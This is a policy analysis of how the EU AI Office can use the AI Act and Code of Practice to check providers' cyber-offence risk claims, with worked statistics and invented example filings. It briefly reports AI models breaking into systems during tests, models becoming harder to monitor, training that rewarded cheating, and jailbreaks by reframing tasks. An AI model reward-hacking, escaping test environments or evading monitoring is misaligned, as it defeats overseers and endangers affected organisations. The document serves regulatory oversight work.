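Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing to ask. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

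A formal request has an advantage over a Model Report because it carries the warning about fines. Suppose a provider reports that its model takes over simulated networks in 12% of runs, but leaves out a batch in which the model reached 30% with a better harness. The specific fine for misleading information is tied to Article 91, so on a natural reading it covers answers to a formal request but not a report filed under the Code. The omission might still breach Article 55, but that would be harder to prove. The AI Office can avoid this problem by formally requesting every cyber run, including the discarded ones.

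### Evaluations

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, in two situations. The first is when the provider's answers to its requests are insufficient to assess compliance. The second is when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. In the second situation it doesn't have to request information first, so it could go straight to testing if it were worried about a model's hacking ability.

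*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the Commission demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the servers that host the model, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also specify a minimum speed and capacity, which matters for a test with hundreds of long runs. The provider must remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. In a test of hacking ability, these would presumably include the model's refusals.

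The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging the Commission's access, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation, for example by keeping the test tasks secret.

Outside experts may do the testing on the Commission's behalf. When it judges their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict approach would cause problems for cyber offence testing, because the companies best at testing models for hacking tend to work for the developers. Irregular, for example, has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

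### Mitigation, restriction and withdrawal

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but oddly it doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission may request mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For cyber offence, it therefore normally has to evaluate the model before it can request stronger safeguards.

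The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article's only condition for this is that the request be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand better protection against jailbreaks, but not before it can have a model withdrawn. In practice, the Commission would find it hard to justify withdrawal as "necessary" if it hadn't tested whether a milder measure would be enough.

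A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. For instance, if its monitoring had missed accounts that scanned thousands of companies, it could offer to limit what each account can do. The Commission can make that commitment binding and end the matter, but can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks it.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. This is the fastest way to stop a dangerous release, but it might not survive a court challenge, because the two articles the regulation is based on authorise detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures.

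### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million.

The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request properly, ignored a measure requested under Article 93, or refused access to a model. Infringing the Act includes breaching Article 55, so the Commission could fine a provider for a negligent cyber assessment without an evaluation first, and even if nobody ever misused the model.

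Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. When setting the fine, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account, which should help a signatory that has kept them. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

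### What the Scientific Panel can do

The panel's main power is to send a "qualified alert" under the European Commission's *Article 90* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a simple majority of the members must support an alert, and the AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The panel may base an alert on information it has gathered itself, so it could start from a published test result like those from AISI.

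The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a call for candidates. The panel cannot force the AI Office to act. According to Uuk, the panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

### The first requests and what followed

The requests of 24 August, titled "Simple request for information", went to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office.

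Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

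Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the security questions. She confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but not all, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received the questions.

The subjects she listed do not include the models' hacking ability. The letters may have covered it, and the AI Office should already have Model Reports from signatories. But by her account, the first round focused more on how companies protect and monitor their models than on what attackers could do with them. Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published the answers.

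A second round of requests for information concerned the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had sent requests to both companies. The AI Office did so after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

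Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Such a case would probably depend on the Act's research exemption, and might do little to clarify how good a Model Report on cyber offence has to be.

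### Staff, contractors and private tests

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit split its staff equally among the four specified risks, nine would work on cyber offence. By comparison, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident alone took three researchers six days at OpenAI. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

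Contractors are meant to supply some of the missing expertise. The European Commission opened a tender for them in May 2025 (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025), worth EUR 9.08 million and divided into six lots (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The second lot is for cyber offence, and the sixth is for software to evaluate AI agents. The contractors for each risk would run risk modelling workshops, build evaluation tools, write a reference procedure and reporting template for risk assessment, and monitor the risk.

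The tender text on AuftragSelect, a German procurement site, adds that the workshops should produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. For cyber offence, the AI Office could use its own thresholds to tell whether a provider's limit is unusually generous, and private tests to find out whether a model is good at hacking or only at benchmarks it has seen before.

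SecureBio (2026) announced in February that a consortium led by FAR.AI had won the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The consortium includes SaferAI, which published the nine cyber scenarios discussed earlier, but this contract doesn't cover cyber offence. It is unclear who won the cyber lot or what they have delivered. A provider therefore can't assume that the AI Office has good cyber tests, or that it has none.

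Several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argued in an open letter to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

### The Action Plan and access to the strongest models

In July 2026, the European Commission promised in its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* to strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market. The plan builds on existing law and doesn't require providers to wait for approval.

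Evaluation before release would fix a weakness in the Code, which requires a Model Report only when the model goes on the market. But the AI Office may not be able to insist on it. If the narrow reading of the research exemption is right, a provider could refuse access until release. The implementing regulation suggests otherwise, because it lets the Commission keep an unreleased model off the market, which the Commission could hardly do without authority over the model before release. Until a court decides, early testing may depend on providers' cooperation.

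The plan also has two measures for defenders. The Commission will work with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity. It will also set up a secure platform where organisations in energy, transport, health, finance and public administration can test AI tools before using them. These measures could help a hospital find flaws in its own software. They are not designed to check a provider's claims about cyber risk, although a good procedure for secure access could help with that too.

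The best public tests of the most cyber-capable models in 2026 came from the UK's AISI, which had access to both Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models. EU authorities had no power to compel access before 2 August, and the spokesperson's December statement suggests that the Commission had not yet used that power over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The Commission may have had voluntary access, since Virkkunen spoke of close dialogue with some developers, but discussing a model with its developer provides much weaker evidence than testing it.

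The AI Office can read AISI's published results, but it won't always find the answers it needs there, because AISI has no reason to design its tests around the tiers in a provider's Framework.

### What the AI Office can verify

The claims in a Model Report differ a lot in how easy they are to check:

| Claim | What the AI Office can do | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds in 12% of runs | Read transcripts and rerun the test | That the provider has disclosed all its runs |
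| Testers matched the attackers' tools and effort | Try a better harness | How hard the provider's staff really tried |
| Criminals would make 1,500 attempts a year | Substitute its own estimate | Classified or confidential threat data |
| Safeguards prevent 90% of the harm | Try to break them | How often real attackers get through unnoticed |
| Nobody is misusing the model on a large scale | Ask for data on closed accounts | Use that the provider can't see either |

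Reported scores are the easiest to check. Suppose the provider reports a success rate of 12%, but the true rate is 25%, above the 20% threshold where a higher tier begins. The AI Office reruns the test 30 times and challenges the provider if the model succeeds at least eight times. It would wrongly challenge an accurate report of 12% only about 2% of the time, but it would catch the false claim slightly less than half the time. With 100 runs and a cut-off of 20 successes, it would catch the false claim about 90% of the time and wrongly challenge an accurate report less than 2% of the time.

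If each run cost USD 168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost less than USD 17,000, which even a small regulator can afford. Proving that a model almost never succeeds is far more expensive, at nearly USD 480,000 in the earlier calculation. That is a substantial share of the roughly EUR 1.5 million in an equal sixth of the EUR 9.08 million tender.

Rerunning a test with the provider's own harness would repeat any weakness in that harness. The AI Office can try a better harness, but the result is informative mainly if the score rises. If the model takes over 25% of networks instead of 12%, the provider's elicitation was clearly inadequate, but an unchanged score could mean either that the provider elicited the model's capabilities well or that the AI Office's engineers did no better. The AI Office would also need a very secure test environment, given what has happened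 in the developers' own environments.

Documents can show some of the effort behind a score. The AI Office could ask for the number of staff hours, the harnesses tried and the computing budget, and compare them with the resources of the attackers in the provider's scenario. But staff hours don't show whether the testers were skilled or whether their manager wanted a low score.

Employees would know whether a provider's claims are true, so the whistleblower tool that Mätzler describes could be more useful than another request for documents. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. Those companies might be the first to notice that a model is better at hacking than its provider says.

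Threat data is harder to check. A provider may have lowered its estimate of criminal activity because of something an intelligence agency told it in confidence, and the Code allows redactions where national security law requires them. The AI Office can then calculate the risk without the secret evidence and see whether it would still be acceptable. If it wouldn't be, the AI Office can't confirm that the provider's decision was right.

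The AI Office also can't observe most use of a model. It can ask how many accounts the provider has closed for hacking, but a low number could mean either little misuse or poor monitoring. The Office could test the monitoring by running simulated attacks from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many the provider detects. This wouldn't work for a downloaded model, because the provider can't monitor its use.

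## What evidence of acceptable cyber risk a regulator can reasonably expect

The AI Office can easily rerun a hacking test, but neither it nor the provider can see most of what attackers do with a model. Even an excellent Model Report will leave some uncertainty, so the AI Office has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### What the Code's principles imply

Three principles in the recitals of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* are relevant to this decision: proportionality, the use of state-of-the-art methods, and precaution, which matters most when data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment.

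For cyber offence, these principles can conflict. If a small provider's model fails a quick set of hacking tests, proportionality suggests stopping there because the risk looks small, but the only evidence that it is small comes from those tests. State-of-the-art testing would be something like OpenAI's expert-led attacks with Astra, which the provider may be unable to afford. Data on cybercrime are always poor, so a strict reading of precaution would block almost any model that can program well, including one a hospital could use to find flaws in its own software.

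The Code's text resolves part of the conflict. Under recital (g), the only specific consequence of precaution is that providers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they account for uncertainty through the safety margin, which doesn't forbid a release. The most sensible reading is therefore that weaker evidence requires a wider margin.

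This reading also allows for proportionality. Suppose a provider's tier begins at a 20% success rate. If a crude test gives 1%, the provider can assume that a skilled attacker would succeed ten times as often and still be well below the tier. If the test gives 10%, the same assumption puts the model in the tier, so the provider has to run better tests or add safeguards.

The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) takes a compatible approach to another part of the Code, on who inside a company should manage systemic risk. It interprets those duties in light of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it can achieve its purpose. For cyber evidence, *effet utile* would rule out a reading that let a provider test very little and then cite the lack of worrying results as a reason to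 do no more.

### Why nobody can prove that cyber risk is low

Attackers adapt to whatever the provider does. If a model refuses to write exploits, they may present the task as debugging, or wait for a better harness. A test covers only the methods that the testers thought of, and its results go out of date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

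Defenders benefit from the same abilities. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that criminals would have found 150 of them without it. With the model, criminals find 60% of the flaws that remain unfixed. If software makers fix 900 first, criminals find 60, fewer than they would have found without the model. If software makers fix only 500, criminals find 300, twice as many as without the model. The model's test scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether it increases or reduces the danger.

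Harm is also hard to attribute, because an exploit carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it. If a country normally has 1,000 successful attacks a year, give or take 200, nobody would notice another 100 enabled by a model. A larger rise might be due to a competitor's model, or to no model. A provider therefore can't use flat crime figures to show that its model did no harm, and a rise would give the AI Office little evidence that the model was responsible.

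Catastrophic attacks are so rare that their absence proves little. Two years without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to 1.5 a year. Showing from experience alone that the rate is below one a century would take about 300 years without an attack, and the models would have changed many times by then.

The AI Office therefore can't reasonably ask a provider to prove that nobody will misuse its model, that no past attack involved it, that it does more good than harm, or that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million. A provider could meet these demands only by keeping useful models off the market or by making up figures.

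A regulator can ask for evidence that would probably have looked different if the model were dangerous. Suppose the AI Office thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is above a dangerous tier, and it can look at either a quick test or a thorough one. A harmless model would look harmless 99% of the time on both tests. A dangerous model would look harmless 50% of the time on the quick test but only 5% of the time on the thorough one. A reassuring result would lower the 20% to about 11% on the quick test and to about 1% on the thorough one. The AI Office should therefore ask how often a dangerous model would pass each test as safe.

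Several other demands are reasonable because they concern things the provider controls. It can disclose all its relevant runs, explain how its tiers relate to harm, let people try to break its safeguards, and commit in advance to what evidence would change its conclusions.

### Numerical limits on risk

Some researchers want companies to quantify how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. It scores one company at 4% for how it sets its risk tolerance. That company's cyber threshold referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the company had not defined severe harm. The best argument for a number is that a company releasing a model has accepted some level of risk anyway, and others can challenge that level only if the company states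 it.

Older industries have numerical thresholds for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation has a limit of one failure per billion flight-hours for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

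No manufacturer could show by flying an aircraft that it meets the aviation limit, since one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion flight-hours.

This calculation is much less reliable for cyber-attacks. There are no decades of failure data for a newly released model, and safeguards don't fail independently when an attacker is looking for a way past all of them at once. The AI Office would have no way to check whether a provider met a limit such as one catastrophe per million model-years.

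A limit can still be useful without that precision. If the AI Office set one at, say, EUR 500 million of added harm a year, a provider could no longer set its own at EUR 2 billion. Providers' estimates would be as uncertain as before, but all providers would be estimating the same quantity.

### Capability tiers and expert judgement

Most leading developers already use capability tiers, which the Code requires for cyber offence. The main advantage of these tiers is that a provider can measure a capability, and an outsider can check it, before anybody is harmed.

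Tiers are only a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tiers often leave out the threat landscape, which for cyber offence would include how many capable criminals there are and how quickly software makers fix flaws. Companies also use tiers differently, some as thresholds for stopping a release and others as steps that each require stronger safeguards. Two companies could therefore report that their models had reached the same tier and mean very different things.

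Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps if it is disciplined. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which planners test a choice against many possible futures. A provider could ask whether its release would still be acceptable if a much better harness appeared, if software makers were slow to fix flaws, or if criminals stole a customer's account. The method is largely untested for frontier AI, but it would at least show whether a decision depends on everything going well.

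### Structured arguments that outsiders review

A safety case can combine evidence that can't be measured on one scale, such as test scores, crime data and the results of attempted jailbreaks. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), an AI safety case is meant to show that the likelihood of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. A safety case therefore still needs that threshold, but it makes the reasoning easier to challenge because a reviewer can dispute one step at a time. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

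The main danger is "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds a related fault in the early cyber template from the UK's AI Safety Institute and GovAI. The template bases its claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyber-attack directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. For instance, 300 failed runs would support that claim only if a model capable of a novel attack would probably have succeeded at least once, and a reviewer needs to see that assumption in writing.

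The researcher Greenblatt goes further and argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made at every stage, and tests such as the one for bird strikes are only one step. An AI company that writes its safety case after training has missed the chance to collect much of this evidence. It should also explain, for example, whether it trained the model on exploit-writing tasks, and whether the training rewarded cheating, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach.

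Greenblatt's worry is still a good reason to involve outsiders, because people who write an argument for releasing their own product tend to look for evidence that supports it. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, external evaluators test the model, but nobody outside the company has to review the whole argument before the AI Office receives it. A review of the whole argument would be closer to the third-party assessment of companies' safety practices discussed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

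The AI Office can combine these approaches. Tiers are best for deciding when a provider must do more, a structured argument is best for explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and a common limit would stop each provider from defining "acceptable" for itself. The Code already requires tiers and a detailed justification, so the most important addition is a common limit.

### What carries over from nuclear power and aviation

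Aviation and nuclear regulation divide responsibility between regulator and company in a way that also suits AI. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and companies have to meet it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar principle from nuclear regulation, "affirmative safety", under which the developer must show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance. The Code adopts half of this principle, since the provider must justify its decision but also sets the thresholds.

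It would be useful to add to the Code a zone like the one between the two British nuclear limits. Many safety regulators require companies to reduce a risk in this zone until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Suppose the AI Office treated EUR 500 million of added harm a year as unacceptable and anything below EUR 20 million as broadly acceptable. A model that added EUR 300 million would fall in this zone. If stricter identity checks would cost EUR 5 million a year and prevent EUR 100 million of harm, the provider would have to introduce them under ALARP. Under the current Code, the provider could probably stop at EUR 300 million if it had justified its EUR 500 million limit and its margin.

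European transport regulation has another test, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to add no more risk than the best existing one. The Code's "similarly safe or safer" route is much like this. The comparison works reasonably well for trains. Relying on it is riskier for AI models, because some people try to use them as weapons and because an accepted model can become more dangerous when somebody publishes a better harness.

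Under the Code, each identified systemic risk must be acceptable, as well as the total, so a provider can't offset a higher risk in one area with a lower one in another, as companies in some industries can. For example, it can't make up for a model's dangerous hacking ability by showing that the model is useless for biological weapons. It can count benefits to defenders when it estimates cyber risk, but it should then show that defenders are fixing flaws faster.

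### Making providers' evidence comparable

Even good evidence is of limited use to a regulator if each provider presents it differently. GovAI found this problem in biological evaluations, where methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ. The AI Office can also see little of how providers respond to worrying findings. GovAI's October report makes nine recommendations and prioritises five areas, most of which would also suit cyber offence.

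| GovAI's priority for biological risk | Would it work for cyber? |
|---|---|
| Evaluate trusted-access versions | Yes, and it is at least as important, because vetted access is a main safeguard for models that are good at hacking |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting | Yes, since providers already see many attempts at misuse |
| Report how well safeguards perform | Yes, if providers also report how often the safeguards block legitimate security work |
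| Map capability thresholds to named responses | Yes, and the Code already requires a high-level version |
| Report uplift in a standard format | Partly, because a common format could last but common tests would quickly go out of date |

Reporting on safeguards would take more work than the table suggests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. For cyber offence, a provider could block 99% of attacks by refusing nearly every security question, so a high blocking rate is impressive only if defenders can still use the model for their work.

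A standard reporting format should include cost. Suppose two providers each report that their model gains control of 15% of simulated networks, but one spent EUR 100 on each run and the other EUR 10,000. A successful attack then costs about EUR 670 with the first model and EUR 67,000 with the second, a difference that the 15% success rate alone doesn't show. The format should also include the number of runs, any human help, the active defences and the model version.

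The private cyber tests in the Commission's tender could make comparison even easier, because every provider would face the same networks. But the AI Office would have to replace the tests often. A format would last longer, so it is probably better to start with the format.

Martino Lena's proposed public list of value judgements would also be easy to introduce, because providers would not all have to make the same choices. However, a provider could still make a poor choice and explain it well.

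### Cost, secrecy and help for attackers

Providers can fairly object that evidence is expensive. At the cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 300 runs would come to about USD 50,000. That is a small sum for a leading developer, but skilled testers cost far more and are scarce. The Code states that risk assessment merits "significant investment of time and resources", and encourages providers to share methods and infrastructure. It also recognises cheaper methods that achieve equal or better safety. A provider can therefore reasonably cite cost when proposing a different method, but cost is a poor reason to leave a serious scenario untested.

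Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires confidential treatment of what providers send. Theft is a more serious risk, because a collection of unredacted reports from every leading developer would be very attractive to a foreign intelligence service. Ziosi and colleagues list the conflict between giving outside assessors deep access and protecting sensitive information as a problem with no consensus solution. The AI Office can at least specify a secure channel for the reports, and its staff could view the most sensitive material at the provider's premises. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

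Some evidence could also help attackers directly. A transcript of a successful test may contain a working exploit for a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and the random samples in a Model Report could include that transcript. The provider should warn the software's maker immediately, and the AI Office should store such transcripts separately and let very few people open them.

The risk of helping attackers is a convincing reason to keep exploits, jailbreaks and monitoring rules out of public reports, but it doesn't justify hiding risk tiers, success rates or limits on harm. Criminals gain very little from learning that a model breaks into 12% of simulated networks, while researchers can use that figure to question the provider's decision to accept the risk.

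### Filing A: a model weaker than one already accepted

These three filings are invented, and they use the earlier tier that begins when a model takes over 20% of simulated networks.

In the first case, a provider files a small coding model as "similarly safe or safer" than its larger model, which has been through the full process. The small model took over networks in 2 of 300 runs, compared with 30 of 300 for the larger one. It also scored 35% on an up-to-date hacking benchmark, while the larger model scored 60%.

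A regulator should need only a few pages covering the attack scenarios, the safeguards and any other relevant differences between the two models. Demanding a month of expert-led attacks would waste scarce testers' time on a model that is very unlikely to need such testing.

The AI Office should send the filing back if both models scored close to 100% on the benchmark. It should do the same if the provider plans to publish the small model's weights but never published the larger model's, because the safeguards would no longer be comparable.

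The next step should be to compare the cost of a successful attack with each model. If a run costs EUR 50 with the larger model and EUR 1 with the small one, the average cost per success is EUR 500 for the larger and EUR 150 for the small. The second figure is unreliable because it is based on only two successes, but it is low enough to matter. Criminals who attack thousands of companies may prefer the cheaper model even though it fails more often. If the difference holds up in further runs, the provider should explain why the lower cost doesn't materially increase the risk, or carry out the full assessment.

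### Filing B: a model just below a tier

The second model took over networks in 30 of 300 runs, or 10%. The 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is about 13%. The provider raises this limit by a third, to about 18%, to allow for imperfect elicitation and future tools, and concludes that the model is below the tier.

This conclusion depends heavily on the allowance of one-third. An allowance of one-half would bring the figure to about 20% and might put the model in the tier. The provider should therefore give evidence for choosing one-third. It should also have results from outside evaluators, proof that its testers matched the criminals in its scenarios, and an estimate of harm that includes help to human attackers. Because the model is so close to the next tier, the provider should have that tier's safeguards nearly ready.

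An average success rate can hide a much higher rate on one network. The 30 successes might consist of 22 in 30 runs on one network and 8 in 270 runs on the other nine. The model would then be very dangerous to any company whose network resembled the first one, and attackers could look for such companies. The AI Office should send back a filing that gives only the average. It should also reject the argument that the model is no worse than its predecessor unless the provider shows that the predecessor was acceptable.

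If the results for each network are reassuring, the AI Office should ask the provider how much the best new harness raised the scores of its last two models in the six months after release. A rise of 10% would support the provider's allowance, while a rise of 60% would put the model in the tier.

### Filing C: a model above a tier, with vetted access

The third model takes control of 70% of the networks, so nobody disputes that it would be dangerous if attackers could use it. The provider gives access only to vetted organisations, which have 5,000 user accounts in total, and argues that this restriction keeps added harm below its limit of EUR 500 million a year.

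The acceptance decision now depends on the controls, so most of the evidence should be about them. Suppose criminals steal 20 of the accounts in a year. Each stolen account allows ten attacks a day, one attack in five succeeds, and each success causes EUR 2.5 million of harm. Each day the stolen accounts stay open adds EUR 100 million to the yearly total. If the provider closes them after two days, the harm is EUR 200 million. If it takes a week, the harm is EUR 700 million, which exceeds the limit. Further tests of the model's hacking ability would add little, because whether the harm stays within the limit depends on how quickly the provider notices the thefts.

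The AI Office could reasonably accept the filing if the provider shows how it vets organisations and their staff, tests the version that vetted customers use, and has good evidence that it detects stolen accounts well within five days. The provider also needs security that would stop capable attackers from stealing the model, and it needs to have defined a higher tier of risk that the model hasn't reached.

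A list of respectable customers is not enough to show that cyber risk is acceptable, because a criminal can steal a password from a respectable company. Jailbreak tests on the public version of the model are not enough either. The AI Office should also not accept detection times based only on accounts the provider caught, since these leave out the thieves it never noticed.

The best question to ask the provider next is how long its monitors took to detect stolen accounts simulated by outsiders, and how many they missed. If the provider has never run such a test, the AI Office should ask for one before the provider admits more customers.

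### A checklist for the AI Office

A signatory doesn't breach the Code merely by leaving out an item marked "Beyond the Code", but the AI Office could still ask for it.

| Evidence on cyber offence | Status |
|---|---|
| Attack scenarios in appropriate number and detail | Required (Measure 2.2) |
| An estimate of the probability and severity of harm | Required (Measure 3.4) |
| Measurable capability tiers, including one the model hasn't reached | Required (Measure 4.1) |
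| A detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin | Required (Measure 7.2) |
| The conditions under which that justification would fail | Required (Measure 7.2) |
| All test results relevant to understanding the risk, with random samples | Required (Measure 7.3) |
| A comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model fully elicited | Required (Measure 7.3) |
| Elicitation that at least matches the attackers in the scenarios | Required (Appendix 3.2) |
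| Safeguard tests that match how much the decision depends on them | Required (Appendix 3.3) |
| Tests by independent external evaluators | Required, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5) |
| Separate results for each test network, and the cost of each success | Beyond the Code |
| A record of how much new harnesses improved earlier models | Beyond the Code |
| Detection times for simulated stolen accounts | Beyond the Code |
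| A limit on harm that the AI Office sets for all providers | Beyond the Code |
| An outside review of the whole argument | Beyond the Code |
| Reasons why further safeguards would not be reasonably practicable | Beyond the Code |
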